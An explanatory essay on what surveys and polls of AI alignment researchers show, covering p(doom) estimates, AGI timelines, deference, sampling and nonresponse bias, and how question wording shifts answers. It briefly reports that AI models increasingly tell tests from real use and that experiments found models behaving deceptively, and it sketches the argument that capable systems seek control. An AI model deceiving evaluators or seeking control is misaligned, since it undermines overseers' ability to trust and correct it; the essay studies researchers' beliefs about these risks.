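# What surveys of AI alignment researchers show about their beliefs and their reasons

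## What these surveys ask and the terms needed to read them

AI alignment research is the work of making advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. Alignment researchers disagree about many things, including how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and which lines of research would make one less likely. Since 2020, a handful of people and organisations, most of them close to the field, have surveyed and interviewed researchers about these questions.

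People use the word "alignment" in different senses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for governments, defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. These humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. In a comment on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), Dawn Drescher noted that by an aligned AI, some people mean a system with a sophisticated theory of decision-making behind it, while others mean only one that tries to act more or less like a well-intentioned person. "AI safety" is a broader term that also covers, for example, stopping people from misusing AI. Survey-writers often don't distinguish between the two terms.

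People want to know what alignment researchers believe because there is little other evidence to rely on. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and experiments on today's systems bear only indirectly on systems that do not yet exist. Funders still have to choose which work to pay for, and newcomers have to choose which work to join, often years before they can judge it for themselves. Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed to serious harm. Expert forecasts are one source governments turn to in response. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is also meant to help governments, summarizes the points on which AI researchers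 around the world agree. Surveys can show the disagreement that a consensus document mostly leaves out, almost by design.

A larger group of surveys covers machine-learning researchers in general, meaning people who build and study AI systems of every kind. One example is RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) mentions another, in which Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 about their views on AI risk. Surveys of machine-learning researchers can't show what alignment researchers believe, or the reverse, because people tend to enter alignment research when the risk already worries them, while Field found that many machine-learning experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

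### Catastrophe, p(doom), AGI and research agendas

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most of the 17 AI safety experts Euan McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) understood the phrase roughly as the philosopher Toby Ord does, to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would probably qualify even if nobody died, and so might a gradual decline in which no single event stands out as the disaster.

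P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the term can cover different outcomes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. Either number could be called his p(doom). If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion website to a book about the danger of superhuman AI, quotes both numbers but objects in a footnote to the practice of giving such figures. Someone may give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't. The page warns that if most people mean the second and everyone hears the first, high numbers could discourage efforts that would have worked.

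Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI system that can do the whole range of mental work that people do. Survey-writers define it differently. McLean asked about "human-level AI" and defined it as a system that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Interviewees would call this a dumb definition and then discuss one they preferred. Other survey-writers also include manual jobs, so their questions cover robots as well. A person's "AI timelines" are their estimates of when AGI, under whatever definition, will arrive.

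A research agenda is a line of alignment work with its own method and its own account of how it would reduce risk, which researchers call a theory of change. In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers study a model's internal calculations to work out what the model is doing and why. They hope this would let someone notice dangerous aims before the model acted on them. McLean explicitly asked for the theory of change behind the work participants favoured, and whether that work could backfire. Those follow-ups matter because "interpretability is the most promising direction" is not very informative until the reader knows what the speaker expects interpretability to achieve.

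### Questionnaires, interviews and polls

In a closed questionnaire, every respondent answers the same questions, in the same words, with a number or a tick, so researchers can count the answers, average them and compare groups. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) describes one of the shortest, sent by Rob Bensinger. In its two main questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Other questionnaires cover more topics. The one in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, covered demographics and personality traits as well as opinions on alignment.

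The numbers don't include people's reasons, though, and people don't all interpret the same question the same way. Bensinger's survey had an optional comment box, which one respondent used to explain their answer of 15% to the question about too little safety research. They had pictured researchers handing a blueprint to some other group, who might ignore it. If they had counted research done while building the system, they wrote, their answer would have been about the same as their 30% for the other question. The comment revealed that their answer would have roughly doubled under a different reading of the question.

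In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer starts from a standard list of questions but can rephrase them, follow up and let the conversation leave the list. McLean chose this format to reach ideas too vague or intuitive for a questionnaire, and gradually changed the questions as participants gave feedback. Of the methods these surveys use, it is the best for learning researchers' reasons, because an interviewee can reject the premise of a question and the interviewer can ask what would change their mind.

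Interviews are a poor way to count how many people hold a view. If McLean writes that seven respondents held some view, the other ten did not necessarily reject it, because not every topic came up in every conversation. At least seven held the view and thought it important enough to raise. The interviewer also decides which remarks count as the same view, and McLean says the result is a personal interpretation that should be taken lightly.

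The newest format is the agree-disagree poll, in which people place themselves on a scale from rejecting to accepting a statement and may add a comment. Brazilek and colleagues ran one in June 2026, partly to plan the work of their organisation, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. They then ran a second, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026), which a panel of alignment researchers answered before forum readers did. Such a poll can cover many disputes in a few minutes.

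It is harder to tell what a position on the scale means. One statement in the June poll was that robust alignment requires some alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Michael Dickens objected that no current approach would work, and that whatever did work would look like neither pretraining nor the training that follows it. Jasmine Brazilek replied that "disagree" was meant to cover this view. That answer also covered people who think the later training is enough, so the poll groups together people with nearly opposite views of how hard the problem is.

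Comments, when respondents leave them, partly make up for this. They range from a chain of reasoning with references to the literature to "strongly agree". One respondent reported weak intuitions against the pretraining statement but could not put them into words. Even that comment is informative, because it shows that the vote has no stated reason behind it.

### Inside views and deference

In these surveys, an inside view is what a person concludes from their own model of the question, setting aside other people's opinions. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to those opinions. The two can differ when a respondent knows that several able colleagues reached another answer, and the respondent could report either one.

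Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, has given both kinds of estimate. In 2024 he put the existential threat from AI at more than 50%, then said that 10 to 20% was plausible once he allowed for the opinions of everybody he knew. If Anyone Builds It quotes only the higher number, which it accurately labels a personal estimate. A reader who took that number for Hinton's considered judgement would overstate it by a factor of at least 2.5.

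A researcher who hears a colleague's argument, examines it and accepts it still has an inside view. *Independent impressions*, by Michael Aird (writing as MichaelA, 2021), uses "independent impression" for much the same thing. An independent impression may take into account other people's reasons for a belief, as far as one knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold it. The distinction can be unclear in practice. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* records an early worry from the economist Robin Hanson, who asked how to classify a fact one has looked up in an encyclopedia.

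Forecasters use "inside view" in another sense, which causes confusion. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of predicting how long a team will take to design a school curriculum. Taking the inside view means studying this particular team and curriculum, while taking the outside view means looking up how long past teams took. A person could take this kind of outside view without consulting anyone else's opinion.

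Deference is holding a belief, wholly or partly, because someone else holds it. In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes deferring to someone because they probably know better from deferring because a role requires it, as when an employee follows the boss's plan. The two can be hard to separate, and an assumption someone adopted to do a job may become a belief. Deferring is not a mistake in itself, since nobody can investigate everything and on most questions someone else's judgement is better than one's own.

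Surveys can explicitly ask for the inside view. McLean, for example, asked interviewees to answer from their internal model and avoid deferring to others. It is doubtful that people can do this. In a comment on MichaelA's post, Emrik argued that the two kinds of belief are hard to keep separate for long because they keep influencing each other.

### Evidence, argument and trusted people

A respondent's belief can rest on evidence, arguments or trusted people. Evidence is an observation or an experiment. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use. An argument is reasoning from premises. A well-known argument is that a capable system could pursue almost any goal more successfully if it controlled more of the world, so it would tend to seek control. One can assess this without an experiment by asking whether such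 a system would have lasting goals at all. Relying on trusted people means believing something because someone whose judgement one respects believes it.

Most beliefs rest partly on argument and partly on trust in other people. Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) gives a candid example, in which a person says that they put their own numbers into another researcher's framework after half an hour's thought and don't know whether they accept all its assumptions. This person is relying on some argument and a good deal of trust. A commenter on Clarke's post added that when an expert gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may think they are weighing the reasons while really using them as an excuse to believe the expert.

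A hypothetical example shows why the kinds of reasons are worth separating. Ruth, Tomas and Ingrid are each asked in a questionnaire for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and each writes 25%. Ruth has run experiments in which models behaved deceptively. Tomas has an argument about what any sufficiently capable system would try to do. Ingrid works on something else, respects Tomas, and has adopted his number. The mean and median are both 25% and the spread is zero, so the three experts appear to agree perfectly, although their reasons differ.

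Now suppose another team finds a flaw in Ruth's experiments, and the deceptive behaviour disappears when they correct it. Ruth lowers her estimate to 10%. Tomas never relied on those experiments, so he keeps his estimate, and Ingrid keeps hers. The mean falls to 20%.

Suppose instead that the experiments hold up and somebody finds a false premise in Tomas's argument. Tomas drops to 10%, while Ruth and Ingrid stay at 25%, Ingrid only because she has not yet heard about the flaw. The mean is again 20%. Some weeks later Ingrid talks to Tomas and also drops to 10%, which lowers the mean to 15% although nothing new has been discovered. Cotton-Barratt describes this lag more generally, saying that people with independent views update on the evidence and the new view takes time to reach those who defer.

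So Tomas's argument had been counted twice, and someone who saw only the averages could not have known. They also could not have told from a fall to 20% whether an experiment or an argument had failed, or whether a further fall was coming. In a real survey the double counting could be much worse. Clarke suspects that people treat one another's timelines as independent impressions when all the knowledge behind them comes from the same ten or so people, which would leave everyone overconfident. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) treats deference as unavoidable and lists a similar danger, the false impression that a question is settled.

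Ingrid's answer of 25% may still have been a good one. It was sensible if Tomas knows more than she does, and Bensinger's wording, "How likely do you think it is", would have allowed it. If the question had asked for her inside view, her honest answer might have been a different number, or she might not have had one.

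## Checking who was asked and who answered

There is no register of alignment researchers. Nobody licenses them, some have no employer, and much of their work appears on forums rather than in journals. Anyone surveying them has to compile a sampling frame (the list of people from which respondents are drawn) or post an open call and accept whoever responds.

In August 2020 Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance which kinds of AI catastrophe they thought most likely (the scenarios survey). In October 2022 Sam Clarke asked forum users whom they follow about AI timelines (the timelines deference survey). AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers the 2024 questionnaire that Berg and colleagues also wrote up, and a separate one for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. For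 *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues had specialists rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, polled the people due to attend (the summit survey). Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) has published the results of the poll that Brazilek and colleagues posted on 30 July 2026.

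| Study | Date | Who ran it | How people were recruited | Asked | Answered | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios survey | August 2020 | Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | Invitations to researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, and to some independents | 135 | 75 (56%) | The organisations listed include neither OpenAI nor DeepMind |
| Two-question survey | May 2021 | Bensinger | Directly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and among former OpenAI staff; through a contact at five other organisations | About 117 | 44 (38%) | No respondent named DeepMind as employer |
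| Timelines deference survey | October 2022 | Sam Clarke | Forum users | No fixed list | 91 | People who don't use the forums |
| McLean interviews | March 2023 to February 2024 | McLean | Picked for variety, seniority and ease of contact | Not stated | 17 | MIRI; people who doubt the risk |
| AE Studio survey | 2024 | AE Studio | Almost wholly by a post on the forum LessWrong | No fixed list | About 125 | No respondent named MIRI or Google DeepMind as employer |
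| Field survey | Published 2025 | Field | Email, mostly to authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS | About 1,090 | 111 (10%) | Most safety researchers outside one fellowship |
| Research priorities survey | December 2024 to March 2025 | O'Brien and colleagues | Invitations, mainly to authors of key papers | 515 | 53 (10%) | Governance specialists, by design |
| Summit survey | February 2026 | The summit's organisers | Attendees | Not stated | 59 who agreed to publication | People without an invitation; attendees who kept their answers private |
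| CaML panel | 2026 | CaML | Chosen by CaML | Not stated | 14 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |

### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Bensinger chose whom to survey by employer, and originally planned to ask only technical safety researchers at five organisations: OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. At the suggestion of Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, Bensinger added the funder Open Philanthropy and people who work on strategy and forecasting. Among technical researchers who named one of the original five organisations, 10 of 15 (67%) gave more than a 10% chance that the future would lose most of its value because of too little safety research. Including the four strategy researchers at the same organisations lowers the share to 11 of 19 (58%).

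Defining the group by employer also requires someone to know which employees qualify. The contact at OpenAI posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, told people to reply only if they fitted the description, and guessed how many did. The contact at the Future of Humanity Institute sent it to a wide group, including perhaps five to eight people who shouldn't count. The total of 117 people asked is therefore rough, as is the response rate. DeepMind's apparent absence is also uncertain, because 17 of the 44 respondents left their employer blank. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, checked whether colleagues there had answered at a higher rate. They made up 17 of the 117 people asked and 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer, about one more than a proportional share.

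AE Studio, a for-profit company, let people decide for themselves whether they were alignment researchers, and about 125 filled in its survey. The company promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, and Berg and colleagues put the total at $3,720, enough for only 93 people. Both numbers are probably correct. A footnote in AE Studio's longer write-up defines an eligible researcher as one with current grant funding, and its counts of people choosing each charity add up to exactly 93. The other 32 or so presumably had no grant or didn't choose a charity. A reader who wants to count only professionals might prefer the smaller number, although it could also exclude salaried company researchers, who aren't "grant-funded" in the ordinary sense.

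One forum commenter doubted that the respondents were the people most readers would picture as "alignment researchers". The commenter had given up on the questionnaire because it was long, and expected that other busy people had done the same, leaving a junior sample. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also reported that 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. These figures suggest that the respondents weren't hobbyists, but they don't really answer the concern about seniority. Most respondents were under 30, only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and nobody knows how many senior people opened the questionnaire without finishing it.

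O'Brien and colleagues selected people mainly by their publications. They divided technical research into areas, invited each main paper's first author, and then looked for more specialists in areas that had too few. This method brings in people who may never have called themselves alignment researchers, such as computer security specialists, but it is probably worse at reaching people who share their ideas in forum posts. The 53 respondents rated only the areas they knew out of 105, so just three of them rated the importance of the area that ranked highest.

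In the Field survey, respondents chose their own career category, and 9.3% chose AI safety. The published career percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of all 111 respondents, but they do fit a total of 86: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Field mentions that only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey, so the career question may have come late. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, 4.29 is 30/7), which suggests that they come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, where Field carried out the project. Seven people, most of them from one programme, are too few to show what safety researchers think.

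McLean aimed for variety rather than a representative sample. Everyone McLean approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews can't show how common that view is. Nobody McLean approached at MIRI was available, and many interviewees criticised the organisation, so the write-up contains a good deal of criticism of MIRI and not much of its side.

### How much of the field the samples cover

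A 2025 count, based largely on organisations' websites, put the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The summit survey's 59 respondents are about 5% of the combined total, and CaML's 14 panellists are about 1%. The 53 specialists in the research priorities survey would be about 9% of the technical group if they all worked in technical AI safety, which is doubtful.

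The count is too low in some places and too high in others. It covers organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out people who do the same work elsewhere. One reader, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, pointed to missing Chinese groups and estimated that the center had 18 technical staff, where the count had 10. Another reader, from a Cambridge research centre with 25 people in the count, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

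Nobody drew any of these samples at random, and that is a bigger problem than their small size. If someone drew 59 names at random from 1,100 and all of them answered, a percentage from the sample would usually be within about 12 points of the true one, which is good enough for many purposes. That margin doesn't apply to these samples, and a larger sample recruited in the same way could be just as far off.

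The field has also changed since the early surveys. The person who made the 2025 count had estimated about 300 technical researchers in 2022. If both figures are roughly right, at least half of the technical researchers in 2025 had joined since then. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and according to the count, MIRI's technical research ended the same year. The scenarios survey and the two-question survey therefore sampled a smaller field with partly different people in it.

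### What the people who stayed silent could change

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who were asked but didn't answer. Bensinger warned of it because people's views on AI risk may affect whether they want to fill in a survey about it. Among those who named an employer, response rates were almost the same for people who received the survey in early May and in mid-May, at 28% to 30%. So a lack of time probably wasn't what kept people from answering, but the response rates don't show what the nonrespondents believed.

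In the scenarios survey, 72 of 75 respondents (96%) gave at least one of five scenarios a probability of 10% or less, given that an AI catastrophe had happened. Another 60 people received the survey but didn't answer. The share among everyone asked would be 53% (72 of 135) if none of those 60 would have given such a low probability, and 98% (132 of 135) if all of them would have.

Let *r* be the share of those asked who answered and *p* the share of respondents who gave a particular answer. The share of everyone asked who would give that answer is then between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range is 1 − *r*, the share who didn't answer. It is 44 percentage points for the scenarios survey, 62 for the two-question survey and about 90 for the Field survey. O'Brien and colleagues report that 52 of their 53 respondents found at least one research area both important and tractable.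 Among all 515 people invited, the share could be anywhere from 10% to nearly 100%.

The researchers who didn't reply are unlikely to have all agreed with each other. If the 60 nonrespondents in the scenarios survey were 20 points less likely than the respondents to find some scenario improbable, the share among all 135 researchers would be 87%. The 96% figure depends on who replied, but a majority of those asked would find some scenario improbable even if none of the nonrespondents did. The survey's finding that 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios is less certain to hold for the whole group. Among all 135, that share could be anywhere from 36% to 80%, so it may not be a majority.

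When more than half of those asked answer a question, their answers limit how far the missing ones could move the median. The median of 135 answers is the 68th when they are in order. If all 75 respondents had answered a question, the median would be their eighth-lowest answer if the 60 nonrespondents had all given lower numbers, and their eighth-highest if the nonrespondents had all given higher ones. That is a wide range. In the two-question survey, more than half of those asked didn't answer, so the 73 missing answers could put the median anywhere from 0% to 100%.

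These calculations cover only the people on the list, so they can't correct for a list that left out a whole company. They can't be done at all for an open call like AE Studio's, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

### The dispute over the summit survey

Of the 59 people in the summit survey, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into preventing AI-enabled human takeover, in which a group of people uses AI to seize power permanently. On average they leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. The organisers described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety.

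A forum commenter thought the choice of attendees and their reading list had helped produce the result. The commenter wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, which the commenter associated with effective altruism and with two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The organisers' reading list pointed attendees to memos in which prominent members of the same circle argued for work on AI-enabled human takeover. The commenter argued that polling the attendees afterwards and presenting their answers as the views of the field's leaders would mostly amplify views that were already prominent. The commenter guessed that the people invited represented around 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

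The organiser who replied agreed that the agenda included talks on AI-enabled human takeover, that some of the most popular memos stressed it, and that some people answered the survey after reading them. But the organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes instead. Memos about the dangers of aligned AI (AI that does what its users want) when those users want power received many votes, while some of the recommended memos received fewer. The organiser didn't have the full data, but thought many people had probably completed the survey before they engaged with the memos or saw the full agenda. Many would already have had opinions on the subject. The organisers ran the survey partly to hear disagreements about how the field used its resources.

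The point about voting is the weaker one. The voters were the same people the organisers had invited, and they could have favoured a memo because the memos persuaded them or because they had agreed all along. The point about timing is stronger and would be fairly easy to check. If the survey form recorded when each answer arrived, the organisers could compare answers from before and after the memos went out. A similar preference in both groups would show that the reading list hadn't produced it, but not that the invitations were balanced.

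The organiser had answered the complaint about invitations by saying that an event about existential risk naturally selects people who worry about it. Another commenter thought the organiser had misunderstood the complaint, since several camps outside the circle in question also worry about existential risk. The commenter listed people around MIRI, the Pause AI campaign, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study multi-agent and political risks, and people around Anthropic, who tend to view racing to build AI more favourably. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

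The commenter who wrote the list was more concerned that an average over a whole meeting would mix the answers of each camp's few thought leaders with those of many other people. They thought a better test of the guest list would be whether it included each camp's sharpest critics of the consensus, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky from MIRI or Dan Hendrycks from academic machine learning. They hadn't seen the guest list and expected it to get a middling score.

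Selection probably affects the forecasts of AGI too. Another commenter pointed out that someone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to make a career in AI safety. Researchers who worry mainly about the harm AI does today often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

### The objection to CaML's panel

CaML's panel is small enough to check by name. It includes the blogger Scott Alexander, the philosopher Jeff Sebo, researchers at NVIDIA, Amazon and the interpretability company Goodfire, and people from Animal Ethics and other organisations that work on animals. The results list 14 panellists, although one copy of the announcement by Brazilek and colleagues gives 15.

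Howie Lempel counted about five people on the panel who work mainly on animal welfare or on whether digital minds can suffer. Adding a sixth who works on astronomical suffering and at least one more who is unusually focused on suffering makes half the panel. Lempel thought nobody would say that close to half of the core researchers in alignment work on these topics, and he objected that CaML had mentioned the problem only mildly and at the end. CaML accepted the criticism and offered to make the point clear at the top, but said in its defence that it helps to have people who have thought deeply about the subject "anchoring the poll".

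This defence makes sense if the poll is meant to start a discussion, which was CaML's main stated purpose. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what alignment researchers believe, particularly about suffering. One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risk. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and forum readers −1.2, the widest gap of any statement. The panellists may know something that the readers don't, or CaML may have picked people who already cared about s-risks. The forum readers aren't a neutral comparison group either, because they could vote only on the EA Forum, although CaML also advertised the poll on LessWrong and to readers of Alexander's blog.

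## Reading the probabilities of catastrophe and what the wording does to them

The newest figures come from the summit survey of February 2026. The organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median of the 59 answers was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a second group gave 50% or more, including nine people who gave at least 70%.

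The question doesn't mention AI, so strictly speaking the answers are probabilities for all causes combined. A respondent's probability that AI causes such an outcome by 2100 could be lower than their answer, but not higher. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, but one wrote that full extinction was fairly hard and that most of their probability came from the knock-on effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

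The organisers also asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of AGI. They defined AGI as one or more AI systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone used them that way. The median answer was 2033 and the mean was 2034. The middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Only 22% of respondents gave AGI at least even odds by 2030, but 73% did by 2035. The 48 people who answered an optional question about the year for a 25% chance gave a median of 2030. Several people said their dates were later because the definition covers manual jobs. One would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

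The range from 2031 to 2036 is the spread of these people's midpoints, and each person may be far less certain than that. A forum commenter pointed to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in January 2026 gave 2027 as his 10% date for superintelligence and 2195 as his 90% date. People with ranges that wide could still agree closely on the 50% year.

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher p(doom) estimates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). Differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates (r²). Even if the attendees had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation would just about have reached zero.

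### Means, medians and the people with high answers

The two older surveys are out of date, but they are useful because researchers from overlapping groups answered similar questions and gave quite different numbers.

| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit survey, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 34% | 25% |
| Two-question survey, May 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because of too little technical safety research | None | 30% | 20% |
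| Two-question survey, May 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | None | 40% | 30% |
| Scenarios survey, August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 23% | 10% |
| Scenarios survey, August 2020 | The same | 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| Scenarios survey, August 2020 | The same, with no further safety work from people in effective altruism and two related movements | None | 32% | 25% |

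The mean is higher than the median in every row because most answers are low and a minority are very high, which raises the mean well above the typical answer. If the most worried respondent moved from 60% to 99%, the mean would rise but the median wouldn't change. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that individual estimates in the scenarios survey ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

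The mean and median together give a minimum gap between the lower and upper halves of respondents, which neither figure shows alone. The lower half can't average more than the median, so the upper half must average at least twice the mean minus the median. In the scenarios survey, half the respondents gave 10% or less, and the other half averaged at least 36% (2 × 23 − 10). At the summit, the upper half averaged at least 43%.

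The median is the better number to quote when describing a typical respondent. The mean is the probability a reader would reach if they thought each respondent equally likely to be right and had no other information. Neither is the probability that "the field" assigns, because only individuals assign probabilities.

### Two surveys nine months apart

The scenarios survey and the two-question survey both went to four of the same organisations, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Yet the median answer was 10% in the scenarios survey and 30% in the two-question survey, and the means were 17 points apart.

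The survey with the broader definition of catastrophe also got the lower estimate. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's definition covered catastrophes that AI directly causes, catastrophes that would not have happened without AI, and futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. War and deliberate misuse both count. Bensinger's 30% was for misalignment, a narrower group of causes, and anyone who gives 30% to part of a risk should give at least 30% to the whole.

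Respondents may have read the wider definition more narrowly than it was written. A commenter on the LessWrong write-up, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, pointed out that the definition technically included a world where nobody builds AGI and a nuclear war then destroys civilisation, if an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but that the instructions should have made this clear and they didn't know whether respondents had read it that way. Another commenter objected to combining the risks of too much AI and too little AI in one number. Respondents who left out the less obvious cases would have given lower probabilities than the definition called for, but this can't explain why the survey's answers were lower than those Bensinger's respondents gave for misalignment alone.

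A gap of 17 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the answers in both surveys were as spread out as those at the summit, where the standard deviation was 24 points. With that spread, the means of two random samples of 44 and 75 people from the same population would typically differ by about 5 points. The mix of employers accounts for only part of the gap. In the published data, respondents who named an employer other than MIRI still had a median of 26% on the misalignment question.

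One of the scenarios survey's organisers suspected that the wording affected the answers. Bensinger had asked whether the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", while the organisers had asked about an "existential catastrophe". The phrases are meant to be much the same, but the organiser thought Bensinger's sounds more likely. Some respondents may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite being given a definition.

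It is unclear how large a loss counts as drastic. In the discussion of the results, Bensinger was inclined to count a loss of 10% of the future's value. Toby Ord's definition requires that most of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. A future that achieved 60% of what was possible would be a catastrophe by Bensinger's standard but not by Ord's. Bensinger left the threshold out deliberately, because someone who expects an AI failure to destroy at least 98% of the value will give the same answer at any threshold. But the threshold could change the answers of respondents who expect a milder loss. One reader suggested asking about losses of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, perhaps not all at once, because each question could influence the next. Neither survey varied the threshold, so the published answers can't show how much it mattered.

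The answer formats also differed. Bensinger let respondents write in a number, while Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list of 33 probabilities starting at 0.0001%, or one in a million. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, one of them 100%. Bensinger argued that listing so many low options suggests to respondents that a low answer is normal. On Bensinger's screen, reaching 65% also required scrolling down three pages, though Bensinger doubted that the order of the options had much effect.

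A proper test would give the list to a random half of the respondents and a blank space to the rest. The scenarios survey contains a weak check. When its respondents imagined a world with no further safety work from people in effective altruism and the related movements, their median rose from 10% to 25%. They probably answered from the same list, and if so, it didn't prevent them from choosing higher numbers, though it could still have lowered all their answers somewhat.

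Who sent the survey may also have affected the answers. Bensinger, a MIRI employee known to think the risk high, had started it after arguing on a forum that someone else's estimate was too low. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger warned that respondents who had followed the argument might have anchored on it, or might have shifted their answers towards Bensinger's view. We can't tell from the answers whether either happened, because everyone had the same sender. The closest test comes from AI Impacts, a group that surveys machine-learning researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads those surveys, tried invitations with different affiliations and logos in 2022, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in how many people replied. But she was comparing response rates, and people might reply to a pessimist just as often while giving more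 pessimistic answers.

Social pressure could also have lowered the earlier numbers. One person who took the August 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% where they expected reputable colleagues to answer 10%, because they feared making themselves or the community look weird. They gave their real number anyway, but others probably felt the same unease, and some may have reported lower numbers than they believed.

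Bensinger's last suggestion was that the survey's length may have mattered, since a two-question form might bring in busier or less interested people. It is hard to tell, even from the published answers, which way this would push the average.

The wording, the answer list and the sender all remain possible explanations, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate them. Several respondents did give some direct evidence about the wording by explaining how they had read the question and what they would have answered if they had read it differently.

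### Respondents whose numbers depend on the reading

One respondent who answered 50% to Bensinger's misalignment question had included worlds that never build advanced AI. They pointed out that a nearly ideal future might require advanced AI, in which case a world without it would fall drastically short. On the narrow reading they considered most plausible, they would have said about 15%.

Another respondent gave 56%, taking the question to be about AI systems doing things that are bad for the future overall. The literal question was about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, which could be good for the future if those intentions were bad. The respondent's answer to the literal question was 38%.

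A much more pessimistic respondent gave 96%. They thought the people deploying the AI might not care what it did, and still counted the resulting disaster as unintended. If it didn't count, they would have said 85%, which raises the chance of avoiding such an outcome from 4% to 15%, nearly four times as high.

Together, these three changes would lower the mean of all 44 answers by only about 1.5 points. But they come from the few people who volunteered a second number, and nobody knows how many others would have given one if asked. The fall from 50% to 15% is proportionally larger than the difference between the medians of 30% and 10%.

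Clarifying notes can change answers too. Bensinger had added a note explaining that the question about too little safety research meant compared with a world that made a huge effort, such as having ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers work for 200 years. One reader, commenting on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, where people guessed the results before seeing them, reported an answer of 2.5% before reading the note and 4% after. The same reader predicted that the survey's mean would be 14% and its median 6%, but the actual figures were 30.1% and 20%.

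After the results came out, another reader wondered whether some of the highest answers were estimates of the probability of a catastrophe if alignment research turned out to be insufficient. Somebody replied that they knew at least one researcher who did assign such high probabilities to the questions as asked, but didn't know whether that person had taken part. So the high answers aren't necessarily mistakes, but one or two might be.

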